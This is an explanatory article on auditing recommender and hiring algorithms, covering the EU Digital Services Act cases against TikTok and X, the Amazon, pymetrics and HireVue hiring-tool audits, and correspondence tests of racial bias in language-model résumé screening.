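Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as redesigning a feature or testing and adapting its recommender system. Under Article 37, the company must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. It later publishes reports on the risk assessment and the audit. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

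The yearly cycle is slow compared with product launches. The first audits of the big social networks covered August 2023 to June 2024, and the public could read them only at the end of 2024. An outsider might wait more than a year to learn whether anyone had checked a feature released at the start of that period. The extra assessment before launch is the only part of the scheme that must happen in time to change a release.

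### What counts as critical

The DSA requires the extra assessment before a company releases functions "likely to have a critical impact" on its systemic risks, but it does not define "critical". The European Commission omits the word in a plain-language explanation of the law, which refers to new functionalities "likely to have an impact". Under that wording, a platform would have to assess almost every change to its ranking, whereas a strict reading of the law might limit the duty to major new products.

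The clause is also somewhat circular, because a company has to estimate the impact of a change before it knows whether it must assess that impact. Like Meta's automated launch reviews, the clause depends on someone already suspecting the risk.

A large change might also not trigger an assessment if a platform makes it in small steps. If a platform raised the weight its ranking gives to viewing time by 5 percent ten times in a year, the weight would end up 63 percent higher. That increase would probably count as critical if made all at once, but perhaps none of the steps would. It is also unclear whether an A/B test on 1 percent of users counts as deployment. If it does, companies must assess the risk before the test gives them their best evidence about it. Otherwise, they can expose hundreds of thousands of people to a feature that nobody has assessed.

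Auditors could have helped settle what counts as "critical" but have mostly avoided the question. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that at least three of the first audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, discussed assessments before launch. All three recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry one out. None concluded that the company should have assessed a particular feature. That would have required the auditor to propose a threshold for "critical", which was instead left to the companies.

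A workable threshold would be based on something a company can measure. For example, a platform could commit to a full assessment whenever a trial shows that a change increases the share of users who get more than half their videos on one sensitive theme. The cutoff of half would be debatable, but an auditor could check whether the company had kept its commitment.

### TikTok Lite

The clearest application of the pre-launch duty so far concerns TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for benefits such as shopping vouchers.

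On April 17 the Commission asked TikTok to submit, within 24 hours, the risk assessment it should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to order TikTok to suspend the programme during the investigation. The Commission was worried about addiction, particularly among children, because it doubted that TikTok could reliably tell its users' ages. TikTok objected that the rewards were closed to under-18s and that it limited the amount of viewing it rewarded each day.

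TikTok suspended the programme on April 24, two days after the proceedings began. It then offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these promises legally binding on August 5, 105 days after opening the case.

The Commission acted quickly for a regulator, partly because it could open a case over the missing assessment without proving that anyone had become addicted. The rewards were also easy to notice because TikTok had released a new app and advertised what it paid users for. A change to the weights in its existing feed could affect far more people without anyone outside the company seeing it.

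The outcome did little to clarify the law. When the Commission accepts binding promises, it closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the rules, so it never had to explain why the rewards programme was critical. Paying people to spend more time on an app is presumably well above any sensible threshold for "critical". The case also did not establish how good an assessment has to be, because TikTok had not supplied one for the Commission to judge. That question came up in the Commission's much longer investigation of TikTok's main app.

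### The findings of 2026

The Commission opened that investigation on February 19, 2024, according to *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*, a summary of the case by the law firm Slaughter and May. In 2026 the investigation produced three sets of preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, published by the European Commission on February 6, 2026, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. The Commission believed that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. It also considered the safeguards weak, since users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the controls.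 KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, points to documents from US lawsuits in which TikTok's own teams expected time-management tools to have little effect on harmful use by minors.

The Commission followed with findings on children's accounts on July 24. According to McNeil, it complained that 13- to 15-year-olds could easily switch their accounts from private to public. TikTok could also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user through its main feed, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. TikTok promised to review the findings and "engage constructively".

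The November 6 findings covered the recommender system in the most detail. They concern the For You feed, the continuous stream of videos that TikTok chooses for each user. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it they get, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes that repeated exposure to these subjects can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

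Commission officials explained the investigation to journalists, including Martin (2026), who reported it in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" posts. They argued that one such video may be harmless, but hundreds or thousands can harm a young person already worried about weight. Content moderators, who judge videos one at a time, would have no reason to remove any of them.

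The Commission acknowledged that TikTok had recognised some of these issues in its own risk assessments, but objected that it had not properly analysed how the algorithm might lead users into rabbit holes or introduced effective safeguards. TikTok's software for varying the feed did not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

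According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the "not interested" button fails because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something. Suppose a girl taps the button on one weight-loss video, then watches the next one to the end because it upsets her. If viewing time counts for more than the tap, the algorithm will treat her as interested in such videos.

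The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed, and gave four examples of what it had in mind:

- rely more on what users explicitly say they want
- stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations
- make the user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

No longer using viewing time to choose videos would probably be the biggest sacrifice for TikTok. Many people never press a button to say what they like, so how long they watch is the best evidence of their interests. A narrower remedy would be to ignore viewing time only for sensitive themes, much as Facebook removed one engagement measure from its ranking of civic and health content. TikTok would then need software that recognises those themes reliably, but it must already have similar software to vary the feed.

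According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The company said they distorted how its platform was built, and that it gave people "direct and intuitive control" over what they saw. TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The European Commission (2026) still described the breach as preliminary in a round-up on November 30, and had announced no final decision by early December.

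### How strong the Commission's case is

Outsiders can't yet judge most of the evidence. The officials told Martin that they had spent two and a half years building their testing methods and had to keep them secret so that platforms could not game them. The concern is reasonable, but it means nobody outside the case knows how the test accounts behaved or what baseline the Commission used. The figure of 20,000 videos is not informative by itself, because the videos could have come from a few accounts that watched only sad content or from thousands of realistic ones.

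The baseline matters here as much as in the YouTube audits, since TikTok could argue that its users get sad videos because they want them. That argument largely doesn't apply to the Commission's finding about the "not interested" button. If someone asks for fewer weight-loss videos and the number soon climbs back, TikTok can't easily say that the person wanted them.

It is harder to establish whether the videos worsen people's mental health. Unhappy people may seek out sad videos, so a link between watching them and poor mental health would not show which caused the other. The accusation about risk assessment does not depend on the answer, because Article 34 requires a company to investigate a plausible risk diligently, even if the risk later turns out to be small. The accusation about safeguards depends on it somewhat more, because whether a measure is proportionate depends on how serious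 the harm is.

Officials said the case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommendations. They also said it had inspired part of the KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September 2026, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

### What TikTok had measured

TikTok's published risk report for 2025 supports at least some of the Commission's criticism. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok discusses rabbit holes in the report under the name "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepted that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules.

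TikTok then placed the rabbit-hole risk in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", together with excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rated the whole category at once. It judged the severity medium-high and the probability likely. After taking its safeguards into account, it lowered the overall risk rating from medium-high to medium. These ratings don't show how likely TikTok thought a rabbit hole was, or how much its safeguards reduced that risk.

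TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is software that avoids showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become harmful through repetition. Isola points out that TikTok did not say how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether it works. TikTok also reported how many people had adopted the controls that users operate themselves, but not what effect those controls had.

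Even a dispersion system that works as designed might not prevent the harm the Commission describes. If the software alternated weight-loss videos with videos on other subjects, weight-loss videos could still make up half the feed. Someone who watched 200 videos in an evening would then see 100 about weight loss. To check for this, TikTok would have to measure total exposure over days as well as how many similar videos appear in a row, and compare users who had dispersion with users who didn't.

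TikTok could once have made that comparison. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he belonged to a control group of about 10 percent of users, and that TikTok withheld from this group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

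A control group is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works, but it leaves some people unprotected against a risk the company already suspects. TikTok's control group was much larger than necessary. It included a tenth of TikTok's users, which is many millions of people, when tens of thousands can be enough to detect even a small change in a rare harm. TikTok could also have excluded minors and ended the trial as soon as it had a clear result.

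### What the auditors checked

An independent auditor might have noticed that TikTok was using removals to measure repetition. The accounting firm KPMG carried out TikTok's first audit. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that KPMG gave no conclusion on the main duties in Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating them. The audit covered the months in which TikTok launched and suspended TikTok Lite. The Commission suspected that TikTok had failed in that period to meet its duty to assess risks before launch, but the audit offered no opinion on whether it had.

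Auditors made the same choice for AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram. Albert attributes it to guidance from an industry group that includes KPMG, EY and Deloitte, the firms that conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. EY said in its Facebook report that it could not be sure it had enough information to form an opinion, because the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

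Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA. The law contains no exception for matters under investigation, and EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors are right that evidence held by the Commission might prove their opinion wrong, but every audit carries the risk of missing evidence, and the usual solution is to state what the opinion is based on. Their approach prevents an independent check during an investigation, when it would be more useful.

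Where the auditors did reach conclusions about systemic risk, they mainly reviewed procedures. EY inspected YouTube's criteria for scoring risks and the reasons given for the scores. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the criteria or assessed the risks itself. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok contained a similar statement. An auditor following this approach could confirm that TikTok had rated its engagement risks and linked them to safeguards without checking whether the feed had become less repetitive.

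The rules for these audits partly allow this, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) requires auditors to test algorithmic systems only if they still have reasonable doubts after other checks. But Holznagel argues that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have given auditors ample reason to doubt recommender systems.

### X's two auditors

X chose FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI did not belong to the group that had agreed to stay silent, and it judged X's risk management even though the Commission had been investigating that since December 2023. According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor among the first 19 to give negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

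FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but could not produce it. FTI also criticised X for analysing its policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach only as a safeguard. It expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created a risk, which is a question an ethics red team would ask.

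X declined to follow the recommendations on risk management, saying that the law was uncertain and the Commission might disagree with FTI. It hired BDO, a member of the industry group, for its second audit, and BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Albert acknowledges that the DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor and that other EU rules make companies change auditors periodically. Still, of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits by late 2025, only X and AliExpress had switched.

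The Commission was investigating X during both audit rounds, so the reports differed largely because the two auditors had different policies. Differences between platforms' audit results may likewise reflect their auditors rather than the platforms themselves. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives it a reason to prefer a lenient one.

### Testing what a system does

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found similar inconsistencies when they compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three narrower duties. One was to give users a choice over how recommendations work. At YouTube, EY changed the settings and inspected the recommendations before and after. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG tried to establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout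 the period and admitted that it could not get enough evidence. TikTok received a negative conclusion as a result, while platforms whose auditors had accepted weaker evidence passed.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also test behaviour directly, by running automated accounts like those in the YouTube studies for days or weeks. This could catch errors that auditors would miss by reading documents alone. In an earlier study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

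One worked example is an audit of compliance with the EU ban on using profiles of minors to target advertisements. Accounts aged 14 to 17 and accounts aged 18 to 25, with the same interests, would be active on a platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would count the advertisements that matched each account's interests. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

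That last step needs correcting, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are treated alike. Suppose a tenth of advertisements match an account's interests by chance. In a test of 100 advertisements per group, a platform that never profiles minors might show minors 10 matching advertisements and adults 15. With samples that small, the difference is not significant, so the platform would wrongly fail. In a much larger test, a platform would pass if 30 percent of the advertisements it showed minors and 40 percent of those it showed adults were matches, although 30 percent is three times the chance rate. Twitter's small first test of its photo crop had a related flaw.

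A better comparison would use only minors' accounts. If a platform ignores minors' interests when choosing advertisements, accounts that show an interest in gaming should get gaming advertisements as often as accounts that show an interest in fitness. A clear difference would be evidence of profiling.

Solarova and colleagues admit that behavioural tests are technically demanding, that automated accounts don't act much like people, and that other researchers have had trouble replicating such audits. They want the tests to supplement document checks, which also cover matters such as security and governance that no test account can observe. Their method needs a live platform, so outsiders can't use it before a launch. The company could run the same tests on an unreleased version, and an auditor could repeat them after the release to see whether the results had changed.

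### Bad actors and design

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the first two rounds of platforms' published risk reports on elections and public debate. It finds no substantive progress between them and concludes that platforms still describe risk mainly as the work of "bad actors". A company that takes this view, as a security red team does, will look for foreign influence campaigns and fake accounts, which are real threats, but may not check whether its own ranking favours divisive posts from ordinary users.

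*Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticizes Meta's report for giving much more space to its safeguards than to analyzing how the risks arise. In *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), which covers the assessments from 2023 to 2025, ECNL doubts that they can provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form.

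Companies have reasons to write this way. It is easier to admit to a threat from outside attackers than to a flaw in a profitable product, and a frank report could help the Commission build a case. TikTok's acknowledgement of "Concentrated Content" may have helped it do that. If regulators punish companies more for disclosing risks than for leaving them out, the reports are likely to become less informative, so the Commission should treat a company that finds and measures a risk more leniently than one that doesn't look for risks.

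The reports of late 2026 were still appearing at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that child safety dominated those already published. Most companies now measured themselves against the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which suggests that specific official guidance can change what companies assess. No similar guidance yet sets a threshold for "critical impact". Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, and its auditor, FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

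Companies also treated generative AI as a risk throughout their services, whereas most had called it an emerging threat a year earlier. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it wrote mostly about images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating X over images made by its own chatbot, Grok. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of TikTok's AI-generated videos had been labelled.

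## Hiring tools tested before use: Amazon's abandoned model and the pymetrics audit

Since 1978, US employers have had a numerical benchmark for hiring, the four-fifths rule, and a company can check a screening tool against it before using it. Amazon found bias in an experimental recruiting model and eventually abandoned it. The start-up pymetrics made compliance with the rule a condition of releasing its models and paid outside researchers to check that it enforced this condition.

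### Amazon's recruiting model

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. Amazon began building the software in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. They wanted it to find promising candidates on the web and rate them from one to five stars. One source said everyone wanted an engine that could take 100 résumés and pick the top five to hire.

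Amazon's team created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. They gave little weight to skills that nearly every applicant listed, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that software looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce.

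By 2015 Amazon knew that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Dastin's sources did not describe the test that revealed this. The team edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but the sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates.

Their doubt was reasonable, because deleting "women's" removes one obvious clue to an applicant's sex but leaves weaker ones that can add up. If a single term lets a program guess an applicant's sex correctly 52 percent of the time, a majority vote of 100 such terms would be right about 66 percent of the time, and a vote of 1,000 about 90 percent, assuming the terms were independent. Real terms overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but Amazon's models had 50,000 to draw on.

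Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. The sources cited both the bias and the models' poor accuracy: they often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon had kept working on the project for a year or more after finding the bias, so it might have kept a more accurate model with the same bias for longer.

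Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems but said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Both accounts could be true if Amazon didn't count looking as evaluating. Either way, if the software ranked a woman too low for a recruiter to notice her, she would have had no way to find out.

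### The four-fifths rule

Amazon's team looked for suspicious words, but a tester can instead measure outcomes, regardless of which words led to them. One such measure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

The four-fifths rule, with its threshold of 0.8, is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US agencies adopted in 1978. The official text allows exceptions to the threshold (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

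Even when there is evidence of adverse impact, an employer can defend a hiring procedure by validating it, which means showing that it measures something important for the job. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

The result also depends on which groups the tester compares. Suppose 4,000 people apply for a job, 1,000 from each of four groups:

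| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 460 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black men | 460 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black women | 360 | 36% | 0.72 |

Overall, the employer selects 48 percent of men and 41 percent of women, a ratio of about 0.85. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 48 and 41 percent, so the ratio by race is the same. The tool passes both tests, but the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.72. Each test averages Black women's results with those of a more successful group, which hides much of the gap. The guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group but not by combinations of the two, so an employer could keep every required record without calculating the ratio for Black women.

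The EEOC may soon rescind its guidelines on disparate impact, the legal term for unequal outcomes from a seemingly neutral procedure. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that rescission would not repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so applicants could still sue over a disparate impact. Employers would lose the official method for validating their tests but would still have to defend those tests in court.

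### How pymetrics checked its models

pymetrics rated job applicants by how they played twelve short computer games based on psychological experiments. Like Amazon, it learned from people whom a company already had, and so risked copying the existing workforce. Unlike Amazon, it tested the outcome for each group before release. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe the procedure.

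An employer chose typically 50 to 100 of its best performers in a role and had them play the games. pymetrics then took a comparison group from its database of past players to represent likely applicants. It trained a model to tell the two groups apart using 64 measurements of how they had played. The training data did not include race or gender.

A third group, used only to test the result, usually contained more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their gender and ethnicity, with each gender and ethnic group equally represented. pymetrics ran candidate models on these players and searched for the set of measurements that predicted best with the least bias. The winning model had to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 across two genders and five racial or ethnic categories. If no model did, pymetrics could ask the employer to reconsider who counted as a top performer, or abandon the attempt.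 *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) notes that pymetrics also released its testing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use.

The impact ratio depends on how selective the employer is, so pymetrics tested each final model at two cutoffs, passing the top 50 percent of players and then the top 30 percent. A model can meet the standard at both cutoffs and still fail at a stricter one. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, but their averages differ by 0.15 standard deviations. The impact ratio is 0.89 if the employer takes the top half, 0.84 if it takes the top 30 percent and 0.77 if it takes the top 10 percent. Clients could ask pymetrics for different cutoffs, so the standard test did not cover every cutoff an employer might use.

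### Trying to defeat the fairness check

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited this procedure in the summer of 2020. pymetrics gave them its source code, internal manuals and a day of introductions to its staff and methods. It also gave them eight of the working files its data scientists used to build models: a blank template and seven files from completed projects, including one with all its data. At the end, the auditors watched a data scientist train and release a model to confirm that the code they had examined was the code in use.

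The auditors first checked whether the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and whether any model used race or gender as an input. They found no errors in the calculation and no demographic inputs.

The auditors then played a dishonest employer who wanted pymetrics to approve a biased model. Such an employer might submit only employees from one demographic group, or have one person play the games 50 times and invent 50 performance records. The auditors manipulated the training data to imitate such tricks. Each time, either the software found a fair model anyway or the fairness test flagged the bias. This part of the audit was red-teaming in the security sense, since the auditors acted as attackers trying to defeat a defence, although the harm was social.

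The software at pymetrics did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the fairness test and releasing a model, because the release system did not repeat the test. Instead, the company required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist to review it. Wilson and colleagues judged this reasonable protection against carelessness and against a single malicious employee. Repeating the test automatically at release would have taken little extra work.

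Finally, the auditors checked whether hidden assumptions could distort the result. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more missing data than others and that groups often played differently, so the median might misrepresent some of them. They replaced the median with more sophisticated estimates and recalculated the impact ratios. The model still passed at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile, so using the median had made little difference.

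The auditors could not fully check whether the test group resembled real applicants. Everyone in the group had applied to an earlier pymetrics client and had chosen to state their gender and ethnicity, as more than 75 percent of players did. pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. That would be the right remedy, but the auditors did not examine it.

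The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the audit's stated limits. They confirmed that the company did what it claimed, which is a narrower finding than that its tool was fair.

### Who paid and who set the scope

pymetrics paid for the audit and agreed its scope with the auditors in advance. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. An auditor who wants more such work has a reason to be agreeable, and a company that helps choose the questions can steer away from those it might fail.

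Wilson and colleagues had considered working for free, but thought this would exclude auditors who could not afford to and would exploit graduate students. They accepted payment instead, with several safeguards. The company paid the full amount to the university as a grant before it saw any findings. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they posted the contract and budget online. They state that their co-authors from pymetrics did not alter the methods or results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountability done well.

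These measures do more to protect the audit's answers than its choice of questions. The auditors agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness and not to test combinations of race and gender, so they could not have found the gap in the worked example. They explain that pymetrics was interested in such combinations, but that regulators did not recognise them, and that choosing a less accurate model to be fairer to these groups might invite a lawsuit. This is a better reason to be cautious in choosing a model than to leave the gap unmeasured. A test group of 10,000, split evenly among ten combinations of gender and ethnicity, would have 1,000 people in each, enough to detect a gap between 50 and 36 percent with little doubt.

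### HireVue's audit and its press release

HireVue sells software that scores recorded video interviews. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). HireVue then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, in which HireVue's ready-made assessments ranked students and other early-career applicants. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

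ORCAA relied mainly on interviews with HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. In effect, it asked them how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. An ethics red team begins in much the same way. The interviews raised problems that the pymetrics audit could not have found, such as the possibility that a speech disorder or a strong accent would lower a score.

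One finding was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the software had been setting aside for human reviewers. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap in how often each group went to a human. It is less clear that the change helped those candidates, since equal rates of human review do not show that the algorithm scores short answers fairly.

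HireVue had also adopted an explicit release rule before the audit. It would not release an assessment if the adverse impact was both statistically significant and large in practice. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, it would advise clients not to use the assessment to reject people. Few companies have disclosed a launch criterion this specific. The rule's weakness was that it allowed small samples. HireVue accepted a ratio of pass rates above 0.8 as reassuring with as few as 50 people in a group and 400 overall. If 350 men and 50 women took a test with true pass rates of 50 percent for men and 35 percent for women, a ratio of 0.70, the measured ratio would still be above 0.8 about one time in four.

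The dispute began when HireVue publicised the result in January 2021. Its press release quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and HireVue (2021) described the audited product as "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business and that the audit was not comprehensive. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because more can be learned from hard cases. ORCAA had also accepted HireVue's word on which fixes the company had made.

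Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting the analysis, in an article reposted by Low (2021). He also objected to HireVue describing its decision to drop facial analysis, announced at the same time, as "proactive". The decision followed months of criticism, and the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board had resigned in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, acknowledged that the outcry had played a part. He told Wired that facial analysis added some value for customers, "but it wasn't worth the concern" (quoted by the AI Incident Database). ORCAA recorded that HireVue had begun removing facial analysis before the audit, so the removal can't be credited to the audit.

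Engler's complaint about the presentation is fair, because a reader of the press release would think that ORCAA had cleared HireVue's software in general, when it had examined one product and listed work still to do. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are just good publicity. They can do both, as the changes HireVue made after the interviews suggest. But a company that commissions an audit voluntarily also chooses which findings to quote. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concludes that auditing will not produce accountability without common standards and regulators to enforce them. New York City later made bias audits compulsory for some hiring tools.

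### What group ratios leave out

Under the guidelines, employers generally need to validate a procedure only if it has an adverse impact, so they can use a tool that passes the four-fifths rule without showing that it works. A tool that picks applicants by lottery would, on average, have an impact ratio of 1, but it would be useless. The models that Dastin's sources said gave near-random results might also have passed if those results had been random with respect to gender.

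Neither audit established whether the tools predicted job performance. Wilson and colleagues, who are computer scientists, did not assess this for the pymetrics games, but the company showed them confidential validation studies, and they urged it to publish the results. ORCAA confirmed that HireVue's scores matched those of trained human reviewers or of psychometric tests. This shows that the software could imitate the reviewers, but not that the reviewers had identified good employees.

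Discrimination against disabled applicants is harder to measure with a ratio. The guidelines do not cover disability, and employers often don't ask applicants about it, so the vendor has no groups to compare. Even with the data, a single rate for all disabled applicants would combine people who face different obstacles. A timed game might exclude someone with a tremor but pose no difficulty for someone who is deaf. pymetrics built accommodations for colour-blindness and dyslexia into its games, and HireVue had an advocacy group check its interview questions for wording that neuro-atypical candidates might misunderstand. Both measures are sensible, and an ethics red team that includes disabled testers could look for further obstacles without needing a large sample.

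Selection rates also depend on whom the company counts as an applicant. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women start an online assessment, 100 men and 300 women give up partway, and half of those who finish pass. The impact ratio is 1 if the company counts only those who finished. If it counts everyone who started, 450 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women pass, so the ratio is 0.78 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. ORCAA reports that HireVue found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting. HireVue could not tell from its data who had been put off before starting, so it planned to survey job-seekers about whether they were willing to take such an assessment.

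## Language models that screen résumés

An employer can now use a general-purpose language model, like those behind chatbots, to read résumés and choose whom to interview. Amazon and pymetrics had to train their models on data about people a company already had. A language model doesn't need such examples because it has already learned from a vast amount of text, but this also makes its biases harder to predict. Researchers look for these biases with a method economists developed to test human employers.

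### The correspondence test

In a correspondence test, a researcher submits applications that are identical except for a signal of the applicant's group, usually the name. If the responses consistently differ, the signal must be the reason. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), résumés with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer.

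A researcher tests a language model by sending it the same résumé under different names, in separate requests, and comparing the answers. This is much cheaper than testing employers, and it imitates ordinary use, as ethics red teams often do.

Selection rates alone can't show whether a model is biased. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones if only a 5 counted as a pass, but White applicants passed more often if a 4 was enough. Either gap might have reflected differences in the applicants' experience or in how well they answered the interview questions. A correspondence test rules out these explanations by changing only the signal of an applicant's race.

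Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, on 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model evaluated each applicant separately and output "yes" or "no" for a phone interview. It gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443.

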